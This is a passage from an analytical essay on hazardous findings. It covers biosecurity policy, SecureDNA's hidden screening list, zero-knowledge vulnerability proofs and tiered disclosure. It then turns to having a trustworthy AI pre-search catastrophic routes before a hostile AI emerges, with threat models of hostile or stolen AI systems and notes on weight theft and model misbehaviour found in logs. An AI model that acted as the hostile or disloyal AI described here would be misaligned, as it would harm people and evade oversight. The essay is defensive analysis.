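Al-Zawahiri's message is unusually direct evidence of an attention hazard, because he was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to flatter American officials. But it is one man's recollection, and George Tenet, a former CIA director, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest to a Japanese cult's nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Both accounts could be true, since that attack probably prompted many of the American warnings.

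Al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons produced very little. The program had a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist couldn't obtain what he needed, his replacement had only a bachelor's degree, and the work collapsed when American forces arrived. Al-Zawahiri had thought finding a specialist would be fastest and cheapest, but he never found a good one. An AI model that could do the specialist's work would make the same attention hazard much more serious.

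Esvelt's testimony also carries this hazard, because he told Congress in public that pandemic viruses would make accessible weapons. He faced Szilard's dilemma, since he could hardly have asked Congress to stop funding the research without giving a reason. Cohen used his bag of sugar to emphasize how easy an attack would be, but a speaker can explain what a defense is for without doing that.

### AI prediction and recent policy

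Esvelt's plan depends on laboratory experiments being necessary to identify viruses that could cause a pandemic. In 2021 he said that software could help predict from a virus's genome whether it might infect people, but that only experiments could show whether it might cause a pandemic. An AI model that could accurately predict whether a virus might cause a pandemic would remove that need, and its user could work in private and repeat the search at little cost. An attacker might still want experimental proof, but a model's record on known viruses, if good enough, could persuade them to do without it.

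AI has already made progress on a related but easier problem. By 2023, researchers at Harvard and Oxford had trained a model on pre-pandemic data, and it anticipated many of the mutations that helped the COVID-19 virus evade immunity. Such predictions are useful to vaccine makers. This problem is easier because scientists have far more data on well-studied viruses than on an obscure bat virus. The best data for the harder problem would come from the experiments that Esvelt wants to stop, so stopping them would also slow the AI models. The February 2026 proposal to restrict the riskiest biological data would have a similar effect.

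If accurate models spread anyway, *p* would rise and the argument against searching would weaken. At a *p* of 80%, even a published finding would need only a 20% chance of repair to lower the risk. The outcome would then depend almost entirely on how fast people could make and deliver a defense.

American policy has moved further against risky virus research since DEEP VZN ended. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. He gave officials 120 days to write new rules, but they missed the deadline. In June the National Institutes of Health ended a network of ten centers that studied emerging diseases, which had a projected budget of $82 million. In its order to one center, the agency called the research "unsafe for Americans" without explaining the risks, according to SafetyNews.

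GAO has asked the health department to publish more about how it judges experiments that modify pathogens. CIDRAP's *GAO calls for greater transparency on high-risk pathogen research* reports that experts disagree about the practical benefits of these experiments. The department could explain how it judges them without revealing dangerous results, and scientists would benefit from the guidance after two abrupt cancellations.

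USAID closed in July 2025. It had told GAO that it spent far more on monitoring disease in people than on collecting viruses from the wild, so its closure has probably weakened the early warning that critics of virus discovery wanted to expand.

### Defenses that need no list

Good respirators and clean indoor air protect against an airborne virus whether or not anyone has already discovered it, and monitoring can detect any new pathogen that is spreading quickly. These defenses don't require a search for dangerous viruses. If *p* is 2%, a general defense that stops half of all attacks cuts the risk to 1%. A search followed by an equally effective specific repair would raise the risk to 5.9%, assuming a 10% chance of a leak as in the earlier example.

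General defenses cost much more than lists of viruses. Esvelt wants the most essential workers to have comfortable equipment that protects them at least as well as the powered respirators that sold for about $1,000 in 2021. At that price, equipping ten million workers would cost $10 billion, or 80 times DEEP VZN's budget, not counting filters, storage and replacements. This is still far less than the trillions of dollars that COVID-19 cost, and mass production should lower the price. But somebody has to maintain the stockpile for an emergency that may be decades away, and workers have to be willing to wear the equipment.

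Cleaner indoor air comes from ventilation, filters and possibly far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that kills airborne germs and seems to be much safer for people than ordinary germicidal lamps. Hear This Idea's *Kevin Esvelt and Jonas Sandbrink on Risks from Biological Research* covers it along with better protective equipment. The owners of millions of buildings would have to install and maintain air-cleaning equipment, and far-UVC lamps can produce some ozone, which is a pollutant. But people in those buildings would probably get fewer colds and less flu every winter, which makes the expense easier to justify than a stockpile that might never be used.

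Laboratories would monitor wastewater by regularly sequencing the genetic material in it and looking for anything that was rapidly becoming more common. Esvelt says that sequencing became about a million times cheaper over 20 years, but a national system would still have annual costs for sampling, staff and false alarms. The system would also find new viruses, but these would already be spreading among people, so an attacker would learn much less from reports of them than from a list of unreleased viruses.

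Early warning of an outbreak is useful only if countermeasures are ready. If infections double every three days, a system that detects an outbreak at 1,000 infections instead of 100,000 gains about 20 days. That is long enough to distribute stockpiled respirators but much too short to develop and test a vaccine in the usual way.

Tucker's alternatives would help with the next stage. He favored drugs that work against many germs, and laboratories and factories that could develop and produce a treatment for a new germ within weeks or months. Both are hard to achieve, and Esvelt cites HIV as evidence that efforts to make a vaccine for some viruses can fail for decades. Clean air also does little against diseases that spread through insects or touch.

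People would still need a specific vaccine or drug to end many pandemics. Developers could start work on one as soon as monitoring found the virus. Publishing the virus's genome at that point would help defenders far more than it would help anyone else.

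## Ways to use a dangerous finding without spreading it

General defenses such as clean air work without knowledge of specific dangers, but many other defenses require it. A company that screens DNA orders has to compare them with dangerous sequences, and a programmer has to know where a flaw is to fix it. People who have a dangerous finding therefore need ways to let others act on it while revealing as little as possible.

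### Need-to-know and its price

The traditional method is compartmentalization, which means giving each person only the part of a finding that their task requires. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, did this on an enormous scale, and most of its factory workers did not know what they were making.

Secrecy endangered workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that they were storing uranium without knowing that too much in one place could start a chain reaction. The experts who could have warned them worked at another site, and the army didn't want the workers to know what the material was for. Secrecy also didn't stop Klaus Fuchs, a physicist whose job gave him access to the atomic bomb's design, from passing it to the Soviet Union.

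Compartmentalization makes it harder for a thief or a spy to get everything at once. But mistakes go unnoticed when few people see the whole, outsiders can't check the holders' claims, and fewer people can work on a repair.

Telling a small group can be worse than telling no one or telling a large group. In the illustrative model, suppose a hostile party has a 2% chance of finding a weakness unaided, and each person who learns of it from the defender has a 1% chance of leaking it and a 10% chance of working out the repair. Telling ten people doubles the risk that the hostile party learns of the weakness and no repair is found, from 2% to 4%, because there is still a 35% chance that none of the ten finds one. Telling thirty lowers the risk to 1.2%. The example overstates the benefit of large groups, since experts who get stuck often get stuck on the same thing, but it still gives a good reason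 to choose people for their ability to fix the weakness rather than for their rank.

### Matching orders against a hidden list

DNA screening machines can block a dangerous order without anyone understanding why it is dangerous. The MIT Media Lab points out that ordinary screening lists have to be public, so adding a newly discovered threat gives would-be attackers a blueprint and a reason to use it. SecureDNA, a free screening system that a Swiss foundation launched in late 2022, is meant to keep both the list and the orders secret. Its designers include Kevin Esvelt, the critic of virus discovery, and several well-known cryptographers.

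*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* explains its system's design by starting with simpler versions that fail. The software cuts each order into short overlapping pieces and looks for exact matches with pieces of known hazards and their likely variants. If DNA makers sent the pieces to a central database, its operator could read their customers' trade secrets. If they sent only hashes, the operator could still hash huge numbers of possible pieces and see which ones matched. Mixing a secret key into the hash stops outsiders from doing this, but not anyone who holds the key.

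SecureDNA therefore gives the key to a separate keyserver, which applies it through a protocol called an oblivious pseudorandom function. "Pseudorandom" means that the results look random to anyone without the key, and "oblivious" means that the protocol hides both the input and the result from the keyserver.

A toy version with small numbers shows how this is possible. After each calculation, divide by 23 and keep only the remainder.

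1. The DNA maker's software turns a piece of DNA into a number by a public rule. Say it gets 3.
2. It picks a random blinding number, 7, and calculates 3^7 = 2,187, which leaves a remainder of 2. It sends the 2 to the keyserver.
3. The keyserver raises 2 to the power of its secret key, 4, and sends back 16.
4. The software removes the blinding by raising 16 to the power of 8, which leaves 12.

In this arithmetic the powers of 3 repeat every 11 steps, and 7 × 8 is one more than a multiple of 11, so raising to the eighth power undoes raising to the seventh. Applying the key directly would have given the same answer, since 3^4 = 81 also leaves a remainder of 12. But the software never received the key, and the keyserver received only a 2, which a different piece of DNA could also have produced with a different blinding number. The real system uses numbers far too large for anyone to work backward.

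The database holds a calculated result, such as 12, for each hazardous piece of DNA, so it can report a match without containing any DNA. Nobody can calculate these results without the keyserver, so the keyserver can limit how many guesses anyone makes.

### Splitting the key

A single keyserver would be an obvious target, so SecureDNA divides the key among several. One way to divide a number is to treat it as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and give each server a different point on the line. One point reveals nothing about the key, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height, but two points determine the line and therefore the key. The designers can require three or more points by using a curve instead of a line. In their example, any three of five servers are enough.

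Each server applies its own share of the key to the blinded number, and the DNA maker's software multiplies the results, so the servers never put the key back together. In the toy example, two servers with the shares 10 and 5 would return 6 and 18, after a standard adjustment for their positions on the line. The product, 108, leaves a remainder of 16, the same number that one server with the whole key sent back.

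The design also has the servers exchange their shares for new ones regularly, for example every two weeks, so a thief has to break into three of them within the same period. If each server had a 2% chance of a break-in per period, a single keyserver would have a 41% chance of at least one break-in during a year, while the chance of losing three of the five in the same period at some point that year would be about 0.2%. But this assumes that the break-ins are independent, which they wouldn't be if all the servers had the same flaw or the same careless administrator. In the 2024 prototype, SecureDNA itself operated both the keyservers and the database.

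### Adding a hazard without announcing it

An expert who spots a new dangerous sequence can use the same procedure to add it to the database. The expert blinds each piece of the sequence, has the keyservers apply their shares, removes the blinding and sends the results to the database. This doesn't reveal it to the keyservers or the database, but every DNA maker that uses the system starts blocking the sequence.

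In 2024, adding undisclosed hazards to the list was still a plan. All the listed hazards were already public, and the designers wanted outsiders to test the system's security thoroughly first. They thought that after such testing, only the expert proposing a new entry and one approved curator might need to know about it. Someone has to check each entry because a dangerous sequence can share pieces with harmless genes, and blocking those pieces would stop innocent orders.

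The hiding costs very little. The designers estimated that $50,000 of server hardware could screen all the world's DNA orders for five years.

### What SecureDNA still reveals

Screening has to produce an answer, so the DNA maker and the customer learn whether an order matched. If the hazard is hidden, they can infer from a refusal that somebody considers the sequence dangerous, which is a small attention hazard. The database's operator learns the length of each order and may notice that two customers ordered the same piece or that an order matched a particular disguised hazard.

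A corrupt database operator could publish the disguised list but couldn't read it without the keyservers' help. If three of the five keyservers colluded, they could ignore the limit on guesses and, together with the database operator, work out the hidden hazards and the customers' orders. Two colluding keyservers would learn nothing about the key.

Weaknesses can also appear outside the mathematics. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) examined the software and found that DNA makers could verify the servers' identity, but the servers couldn't reliably tell who was contacting them. A corrupt keyserver could therefore pose as an honest DNA maker and use up that maker's allowance of guesses. The paper rated the risk as low, and SecureDNA fixed the problem in version 1.1.0.

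When the auditors reported the flaw, SecureDNA told them that it relies heavily on monitoring to catch people trying to extract the list. Its documentation didn't mention this, and the auditors never saw the monitoring software. Secrecy is defensible here, because an attacker who knew what triggers an alarm could avoid it. But secrecy also means that outsiders have to take SecureDNA's word for its main defense against such attempts.

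SecureDNA also told the auditors that hiding the list isn't very important, since most of the hazards are already public. Sherman and colleagues disagreed, and noted that a much simpler design would work if the list didn't need hiding. The complicated design is therefore useful mainly if experts eventually add hazards that the public doesn't know about.

Those entries would need protection for a long time. The disguise depends on the same sort of mathematics as older public-key methods, so a stolen copy, like a recorded message, could become readable once someone builds a powerful enough quantum computer. *Efficient Distributed Oblivious Pseudorandom Functions from LWE* (Propson, 2023) proposes a version that uses a lattice problem instead, as the main post-quantum standards do. The lattice version seems worth adopting before anyone adds a hazard that could stay dangerous for decades.

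### Proving that a finding exists

SecureDNA works because a machine can carry out the repair. More often, a person has to do it and may need persuading. If someone reports a software flaw privately, the maker may ignore it, but publishing the details helps attackers. A zero-knowledge proof offers a way to persuade the maker without helping attackers. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a way for one party to convince another that a claim is true without revealing anything else about the evidence.

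In the toy example, suppose everyone knows that the key turns 3 into 12, and the keyserver has to prove that it holds the key, 4, without revealing it. It picks a random number, say 6, and announces the remainder of 3^6, which is 16. The other party flips a coin. On heads, the keyserver reveals the 6, and anyone can check that 3^6 leaves a remainder of 16. On tails, it reveals only the sum 6 + 4 = 10, and anyone can check that 3^10 leaves the same remainder as 16 × 12.

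Neither answer reveals the key, because the keyserver picks a new random number for each round. An impostor can prepare for heads or for tails but not for both, so each round has a 50% chance of exposing it. An impostor's chance of passing 20 rounds is less than one in a million.

For a software flaw, a simulation of the whole program replaces the equation. Josh Baron, who ran a research program on such proofs at DARPA, the US military's research agency, told SC Media that software can be described as a circuit that outputs 1 if an exploit works and 0 otherwise. The finder proves that they have an input that produces a 1.

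DARPA's *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021) reports the first results. The security company Trail of Bits locked a smart lock, threw away the key, opened the lock through a flaw in its chip, and proved it had opened the lock without revealing how. The research company Galois took about eight minutes to prove that a graphics tool for an old games console contained a known flaw.

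Cuéllar and colleagues then extended the method to larger programs, including an old version of OpenSSL with the Heartbleed flaw. The OpenSSL proof took almost three days in April 2022 and less than eight hours by March 2024, according to Galois' *SIEVE*. Galois' *Advancing the State of the Art in Zero Knowledge Proofs* reports that the proof time for the graphics tool fell from 17 minutes to 93 seconds.

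All of these demonstrations used flaws that people already knew about. A public proof of a new flaw would still reveal which program has it and, with the *Cheesecloth* tool, what general kind of flaw it is. Now that AI can search a program with little effort, that may be most of what an attacker needs. The program's maker also eventually needs the full details to write a fix, so a proof is most useful when the maker refuses to believe the report or act on it. In a private report, an ordinary demonstration is simpler.

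### Google's secret circuits

In March 2026, researchers at Google used a zero-knowledge proof to announce a result about the cryptography behind Bitcoin. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 qubits, its basic units, could break that cryptography within minutes. That is about a twentieth of the earlier estimate, but still far more qubits than any existing machine has.

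Google's team had previously published its circuits, the detailed instructions that a quantum computer would follow. This time it withheld them in case an attacker used them. It published the estimates because people who thought the danger was further away might delay switching to safer cryptography. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, say Google also consulted the US government, and they urge other researchers to take the same approach.

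The proof covered the most resource-intensive part of the attack. A program tested a secret circuit on about 9,000 inputs and counted the resources it used, and the proof showed that the program had run and the circuit had passed. The inputs depended on a digital fingerprint of the circuit, so the researchers couldn't choose easy ones. Babbush and colleagues admit that the proof revealed two things about their method, but earlier work had used both.

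In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, Aaronson was reminded of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who calculated in 1940 how much uranium a bomb would need and didn't publish the answer. But Google's secret lasted only about two months.

The first problem was that the proof could be forged. On April 17, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) described how the company had used bugs in Google's testing program to forge a proof of a better circuit. The forged proof passed Google's check, even though the circuit supposedly needed none of the most demanding operations. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific results were unaffected. But if the software behind such a proof is faulty, readers have little else to check, because the evidence is hidden.

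Then, in early June, the French researcher Schrottenloher (2026) published an open design in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. It needed about 1.5% more qubits than Google's design and at least 6.5% fewer of the most resource-intensive operations. Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who had found the original improvement, congratulated him and wrote in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that readers could have worked out the key ideas from Google's earlier papers.

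More than 100 people and their AI agents also improved the circuits in an open contest, which Gidney calls a direct consequence of Google's paper. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 26 the best entry had reduced a combined measure of qubits and resource-intensive operations to less than half of Google's figure. The contest's task was slightly easier, so the comparison isn't exact. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation is an author of both *ECDSA.Fail* and Google's paper, which withheld the circuits.

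Gidney gives three reasons why such proofs will probably fail to keep similar secrets. Announcing that you have a secret attracts people to the problem, knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find, and a violent adversary can learn from the proof whom to coerce. He concludes that "we should just publish openly".

He seems right about this kind of result. Many people could work on the problem, a computer could score their attempts, and nobody yet had a machine that could use the answer. In the illustrative model, withholding the circuits kept the chance of a leak low, but announcing the result raised the chance that others would discover it. That added risk of discovery would be much more serious for a weakness that attackers could exploit today. A proof also has to state what it is about, so Anthropic and OpenAI could hardly have published one in December 2026 without naming the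 cryptography they had found weaknesses in, which they wanted to keep secret.

### Deciding who may see a finding

When people need to understand a dangerous finding to fix the problem, somebody must decide whom to tell. Two proposals from 2026 address this decision for research on AI risk.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) discusses models that trace the steps from a hazard to harm and estimate how likely each step is. Regulators increasingly ask AI companies for this sort of analysis. A good model of an AI-assisted attack shows which step is hardest, so attackers could also use it to decide where to concentrate. Jackson, Raman and colleagues called for "transparent and tiered disclosure" after a workshop with 22 experts. A sensible version might be to publish the method and the overall estimate, show independent evaluators the individual steps, and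 reserve the most sensitive details for people who can strengthen the defenses.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code for researchers that includes four levels of disclosure and a procedure for ruling on information hazards. The code also asks for independent verification, which seems to be rare. In a pilot check of only ten papers on AI alignment, none cited an independent test of its main claim. If researchers seldom check one another's published work, they are even less likely to catch errors in work they can't see.

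The usual objection to any such system is that a company could claim an information hazard to hide an embarrassing flaw, a disappointing safety test or a commercial advantage, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether the hazard was real. Navaie intends the four levels to allow for commercial confidentiality as well as information hazards. Both can be legitimate reasons for secrecy, but a company should have to say which one it is claiming.

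A standing committee with a documented procedure would make the excuse harder to abuse. Written criteria would require anyone who wanted to withhold a finding to explain who could misuse it and how much the withheld details would help them. A public log of decisions that left out the findings themselves would let outsiders notice if a company mostly withheld results that made it look bad. A review date would end the secrecy unless someone could still justify it. Trail of Bits notes that the recommended practice in software is to publish the technical details 30 days after a patch becomes available. Reviewers looking at Google's circuits in June would have found very little left to protect.

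These rules answer only part of the objection. A committee can't rule on a finding that nobody submits, and a committee that a company appoints and pays may approve whatever the company wants. Any member who reads a finding could leak it. The log can also reveal information, since a new entry from a laboratory known for cryptography would prompt the same sort of guesses as the laboratory's silence did. Publishing only totals every six months would reveal less to attackers but make abuse harder to spot. Protecting employees who report hidden findings would help with cases that never reach a committee.

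### What each method protects against

| Method | Outsiders who steal or read something | Dishonest insiders | Inference from the repair or announcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Need-to-know division | A single theft yields less | Each insider knows only a part | No protection |
| SecureDNA's hidden matching | The stolen list is unreadable without enough keyservers | Good protection unless enough keyservers collude, but the expert and the curator still know | A new entry is invisible until an order matches it |
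| Zero-knowledge proof | Readers don't get the evidence | No protection, since the finders know everything | Weak, because the proof confirms that there is something to find |
| Access committee | Depends on how securely members store the finding | Keeps out some risky people but adds new readers | Can delay an announcement until a repair is ready |

The last column is the hardest to improve. SecureDNA does well there because DNA makers send their orders to the list, so the list never has to leave the database. A software maker can't do the same for programs that run on other people's computers, because the patch points to the flaw. Flaws are much easier to fix quietly in software that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can repair it without giving out the code.

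## An early AI searching for what a later AI could use

Hidden lists, proofs and access committees protect findings mainly from people. Some researchers worry more about a later AI system that is hostile to humanity and better than any human at finding ways to cause harm. One proposal is to have a trustworthy AI, while it is still ahead, search for every way to cause a catastrophe with few resources. People would then block each one, leaving none for a later hostile AI to use. Project Glasswing is a small version of this plan that covers only software and has a lead of perhaps six to twelve months.

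### The argument and its gaps

The premises come from published work, but some of the steps between them are a reconstruction. Bostrom suggests that there may be cheap ways to cause a catastrophe. He adds that the world becomes permanently vulnerable if protection against one of them is impossible and people don't lose the technology.

Nielsen calls such routes "recipes for ruin". To show how people could live beside one without suspecting it, he imagines a planet whose air smothers ordinary fires but whose sand would burn fiercely if lit. The inhabitants would think such a fire absurd until they had learned a lot of chemistry, after which they could start one easily. He also describes a rough opposite of Bostrom's view, the Friendly World Hypothesis, on which capabilities like this are extremely unlikely to appear. If that is right, the search will mostly be wasted effort.

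The reason to search early is that people may not be able to protect themselves from a hostile AI by copying what it does. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) proposes the working assumption that they can. If people control most of the world's resources and have AI systems as able as the hostile one, their AI could also do whatever the hostile AI does to gain lasting influence, so they should keep roughly their share. The paper then lists ways this could fail. For example, trustworthy AI may be hard to build, which would leave people without an equally able system on their side. People also need food, clean air and medicine, which an AI doesn't, so it could threaten them in ways they can't return. If it attacked with a pathogen, for instance, copying the attack wouldn't protect anyone.

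The remaining option is to develop protection in advance. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, because the order in which technologies arrive can matter even if they all arrive eventually. Nielsen notes that Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, has argued for something similar, and that neither Buterin nor Bostrom explains how to make markets pay for it. This proposal has the same gap, since an AI company could pay for a search and still find nobody willing to pay for the repairs.

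| Step in the argument | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- |
| Cheap routes to catastrophe may exist | Bostrom, who leaves the question open |
| A search that understanding directs finds weapons that chance would not | Nielsen |
| An AI could find most of the cheap routes | Reconstruction, extending results in software and cryptography |
| A trustworthy AI can match a hostile one in most contests, but human fragility is an exception | Christiano |
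| People should therefore close the routes before a hostile AI exists | Reconstruction, using Bostrom's point about order |
| The repairs will hold against a later and perhaps more capable AI | Reconstruction |

The last step is the most doubtful, because a hostile AI needs only one open route. If there are ten routes and people have an independent 90% chance of closing each, the chance that they close all ten is about 35%. Even at 99% each, the chance is only about 90%. A later, more capable AI could also find routes the searcher missed. Closing most routes could still help if the rest take longer to use or are easier to notice, because people would have more time to respond.

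### Three hostile AI systems

A hostile AI as able as the searcher could probably repeat most of the search, so a stolen vulnerability map would mainly save it time and help it avoid notice. If each finding took 60 hours, as the attack on HAWK did, one copy of the model would need almost seven years to make 1,000 findings. A thousand copies could do it in two and a half days, but they would need a lot of hardware, and somebody might notice. Reading a stolen map takes moments and attracts little attention. The map would be more valuable if some findings depended on laboratory experiments, which even a very able AI can't repeat by reasoning alone.

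A weaker AI with access to the findings would gain options it could never have found itself. It might be an older model, or one that a group without much money has downloaded and modified. It would lack the skill to carry out some of the findings, but it could pick the easiest one.

A stolen copy of the searcher would immediately have the searcher's skill. If the thief also took the findings, the copy could act on them before people had repaired much, since the theft might happen the day after the search ended.

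The table applies the illustrative model to all three, with invented chances of unaided discovery.

| Hostile AI | Finds the weakness unaided | Gets the finding from the defender | Chance of repair needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As able as the searcher | 90% | 10% | About 1% |
| Weaker | 10% | 10% | About 47% |
| Stolen copy that has the findings | 90% | 100% | 10% |

The figure for the stolen copy is fairly low because a thief would get the skill even if the company had never run a defensive search. But the repair has to be ready before the copy acts, and people may have had only days to work on it.

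### One map, two kinds of enemy

If the only enemy were an equally able AI that nobody had built yet, almost any chance of repair would justify the search. If the enemies include human groups with a 2% chance of finding the weakness, the chance of repair has to exceed about 83% to justify it. Both kinds of enemy could get the same findings from the defender's search. The human groups already exist, while the hostile AI may be years away or may never appear, so a leak could cause a catastrophe long before the search had protected anyone from that AI.

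Suppose the repair has a 30% chance of being ready before a human group could use a leaked finding. It has an 80% chance of being ready before a hostile AI appears, because people have more years to finish it. With a 10% chance of a leak, the search raises the risk posed by human groups from 2% to about 8%. If a hostile AI does appear, the search cuts the risk it poses from 90% to about 18%. If both would do equal harm, the search lowers the total risk only if such an AI has more than about a 9% chance of appearing. If the AI would do ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to just under 1%.

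Someone who thinks a hostile AI is fairly likely and someone who thinks it is far-fetched can accept the same model and reach opposite conclusions about whether to search. They should still agree that the search is worthwhile if the repair is likely enough to be ready before a human group could use a leak. An 83% chance would be enough even for someone who thought a hostile AI impossible.

The assumed 10% chance of a leak is also optimistic for a map that has to stay secret for a long time, since over ten years it allows a risk of only about 1% a year. Even if the chance of a leak were 50%, the required chance of repair against the later AI would rise only from about 1% to 5%. Poor security therefore barely weakens the case for searching ahead of a later AI, but it greatly increases the danger in the meantime.

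### Where findings persist

Running a model doesn't normally change its weights, so a thief who copied only the weights after a search would get the model's skill at finding weaknesses but not the weaknesses it found. That changes if the company trains the model further on records of the search.

During a long task, the software around an AI model may condense the model's earlier work into a shorter record so that it can continue. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports that a flaw in OpenAI's version of this process let researchers at the company Xint move saved reasoning from one model to another. The report was about copying capabilities, not dangerous findings, but a saved record of a vulnerability search would also be worth protecting because it could be moved to another model.

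Logs are harder to keep track of because there are so many. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of model tests for a particular kind of incident and missed a relevant set. After finding another case in August, it widened the search to about 481 million records. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which a model then reviewed. A company that wanted to remove every mention of a finding would face a similar job, made harder because the finding may not contain any obvious words to search for.

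Later models can learn of findings from any of these records, because developers often train new models on older models' work. A description of a weakness could enter the training data in a summary, a code comment or a discussion of the repair. If 10,000 records mention dangerous findings and a filter catches 99.9% of them, ten remain in the training data. The later model might not memorize those ten, but nobody could be sure of that.

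People also remember findings. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem, how to protect ideas that make AI systems better. Such ideas are much harder to contain than weights because they are compact and spread through code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The paper recommends increasingly strict compartmentalization, which at the highest levels means isolated facilities, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A company could impose those conditions on a small search team more easily than on its whole research staff.

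### Theft of the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids nearly all the cost of making it. RAND (2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, while running a model of that period cost less than a cent per 750 words. RAND also counted at least one case, and arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time leaking permanently, citing leaks from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

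RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways of stealing weights and defined five levels of security, which have become the usual yardstick.

| Level | Attackers that it would probably stop |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Most professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups and disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
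| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes that estimate to two people familiar with the matter. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) describes both companies as below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems.

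Anthropic said in its August risk report that its current safeguards don't cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers with new chains of zero-days, and that no leading developer could stop them. This roughly matches an estimate in *Security*, a talk from the task force writing a standard for level 5, that most leading laboratories are between levels 2 and 3. The companies whose models found the cryptographic weaknesses therefore probably can't stop a determined state from stealing those models.

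Standards for better protection are only beginning to appear. In May 2026 the task force published the first version of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The program of a July workshop at NIST (2026) included talks on that work and on a RAND standard for level 3. Later that month NIST released a draft analysis of threats to AI data centers, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), and took comments until late September. These documents will protect a model only after a company rebuilds its systems to follow them, which could take years at level 5.

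The size of the weights helps defenders somewhat. The largest models take up terabytes, and copying one terabyte at one megabyte a second takes more than 11 days. For level 4, RAND recommends hardware that limits how fast data can leave. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) warns that a thief who can compress the weights can defeat some of this protection. A speed limit does almost nothing to protect the findings, because at the same speed a page of text would get out in a few thousandths of a second.

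A rival can also copy some of a model's ability without obtaining its weights, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation. In September 2026 three US agencies said that six Chinese companies had done this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The copy would probably be weaker than the original, and it would contain the original's findings only if the original had revealed them in its answers. But it could raise the chance that someone independently discovers each weakness it is able to find.

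### Leaving less behind

One remedy is to keep the repair and discard the finding. This works best when the repair reveals little, as with the switch to post-quantum cryptography, because a capable reader can sometimes work out the finding from the repair. Nielsen describes how Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told a journalist that a crude bomb could be very simple but refused to describe it. A physicist who read the interview worked out a design anyway. A later AI could presumably work out vulnerabilities from many patches and safety rules in the same way. This would matter until everyone had adopted the repairs, and some would be slow to do so.

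Discarding the finding also makes the repair harder to maintain. The screening companies needed the old protein designs to retest their software, and programmers sometimes reintroduce flaws fixed years earlier. A defender could keep an automatic test that reports only whether a weakness has returned, but anyone who stole the test might be able to work out the weakness from it.

Deleting records conflicts with good security. RAND recommends access logs from level 1, logs of all sensitive interactions from level 2 and hardware protection for monitoring logs at level 4. Without logs, a company is unlikely to notice that an employee copied something or that the searcher misbehaved. Anthropic discovered in August what a model had done in January only because it had kept records. Records also let a company warn the right people after a theft, as the NSA warned Microsoft. A reasonable compromise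 is to store the details offline under several people's control, and delete them once the repair has been made almost everywhere and a review has found nothing wrong with the search.

Developers could also train successors without the findings. This does little against a later AI that is as capable as the searcher, because it can find the same weaknesses again. It helps more with the weaker models that a company sells or lets people download, which human groups are likely to use. A company should therefore filter the findings out of its public models' training data first, even if it can't prevent its most capable system from rediscovering them.

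Searching one domain at a time would limit what a single theft could reveal, because people could finish repairing weaknesses in power grids, say, before anyone looked for weaknesses in food supplies. But if there were ten domains and each took three years, the last repair would arrive in 30 years, perhaps long after the hostile AI. The searcher might also miss dangers that arise from a combination of domains. Searching two or three domains at once, and moving on when repairs rather than searches are complete, seems better than searching one at a time or all at once.

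The most useful restriction is to search only where repair is feasible. A search can't lower the risk from either kind of enemy where no repair is possible, so defenders would do better to spend the money on general defenses such as clean air. They can't always tell in advance which weaknesses they could repair, but they often know whether repair is usually possible in a given domain. For example, software makers can issue patches, but nobody can recall a pathogen.

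This restriction means giving up the promise to close every route. It also requires discipline, because the most alarming questions are often about vulnerabilities that can't be fixed. Nielsen admits that he feels tempted to pursue such questions, and compares the temptation to what the physicist Freeman Dyson called the "glitter" of nuclear weapons. He thinks scientists should resist trying to prove that recipes for ruin exist. An AI working through a list of instructions may not hold back unless somebody has clearly told it where to stop.

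### A searcher of uncertain loyalty

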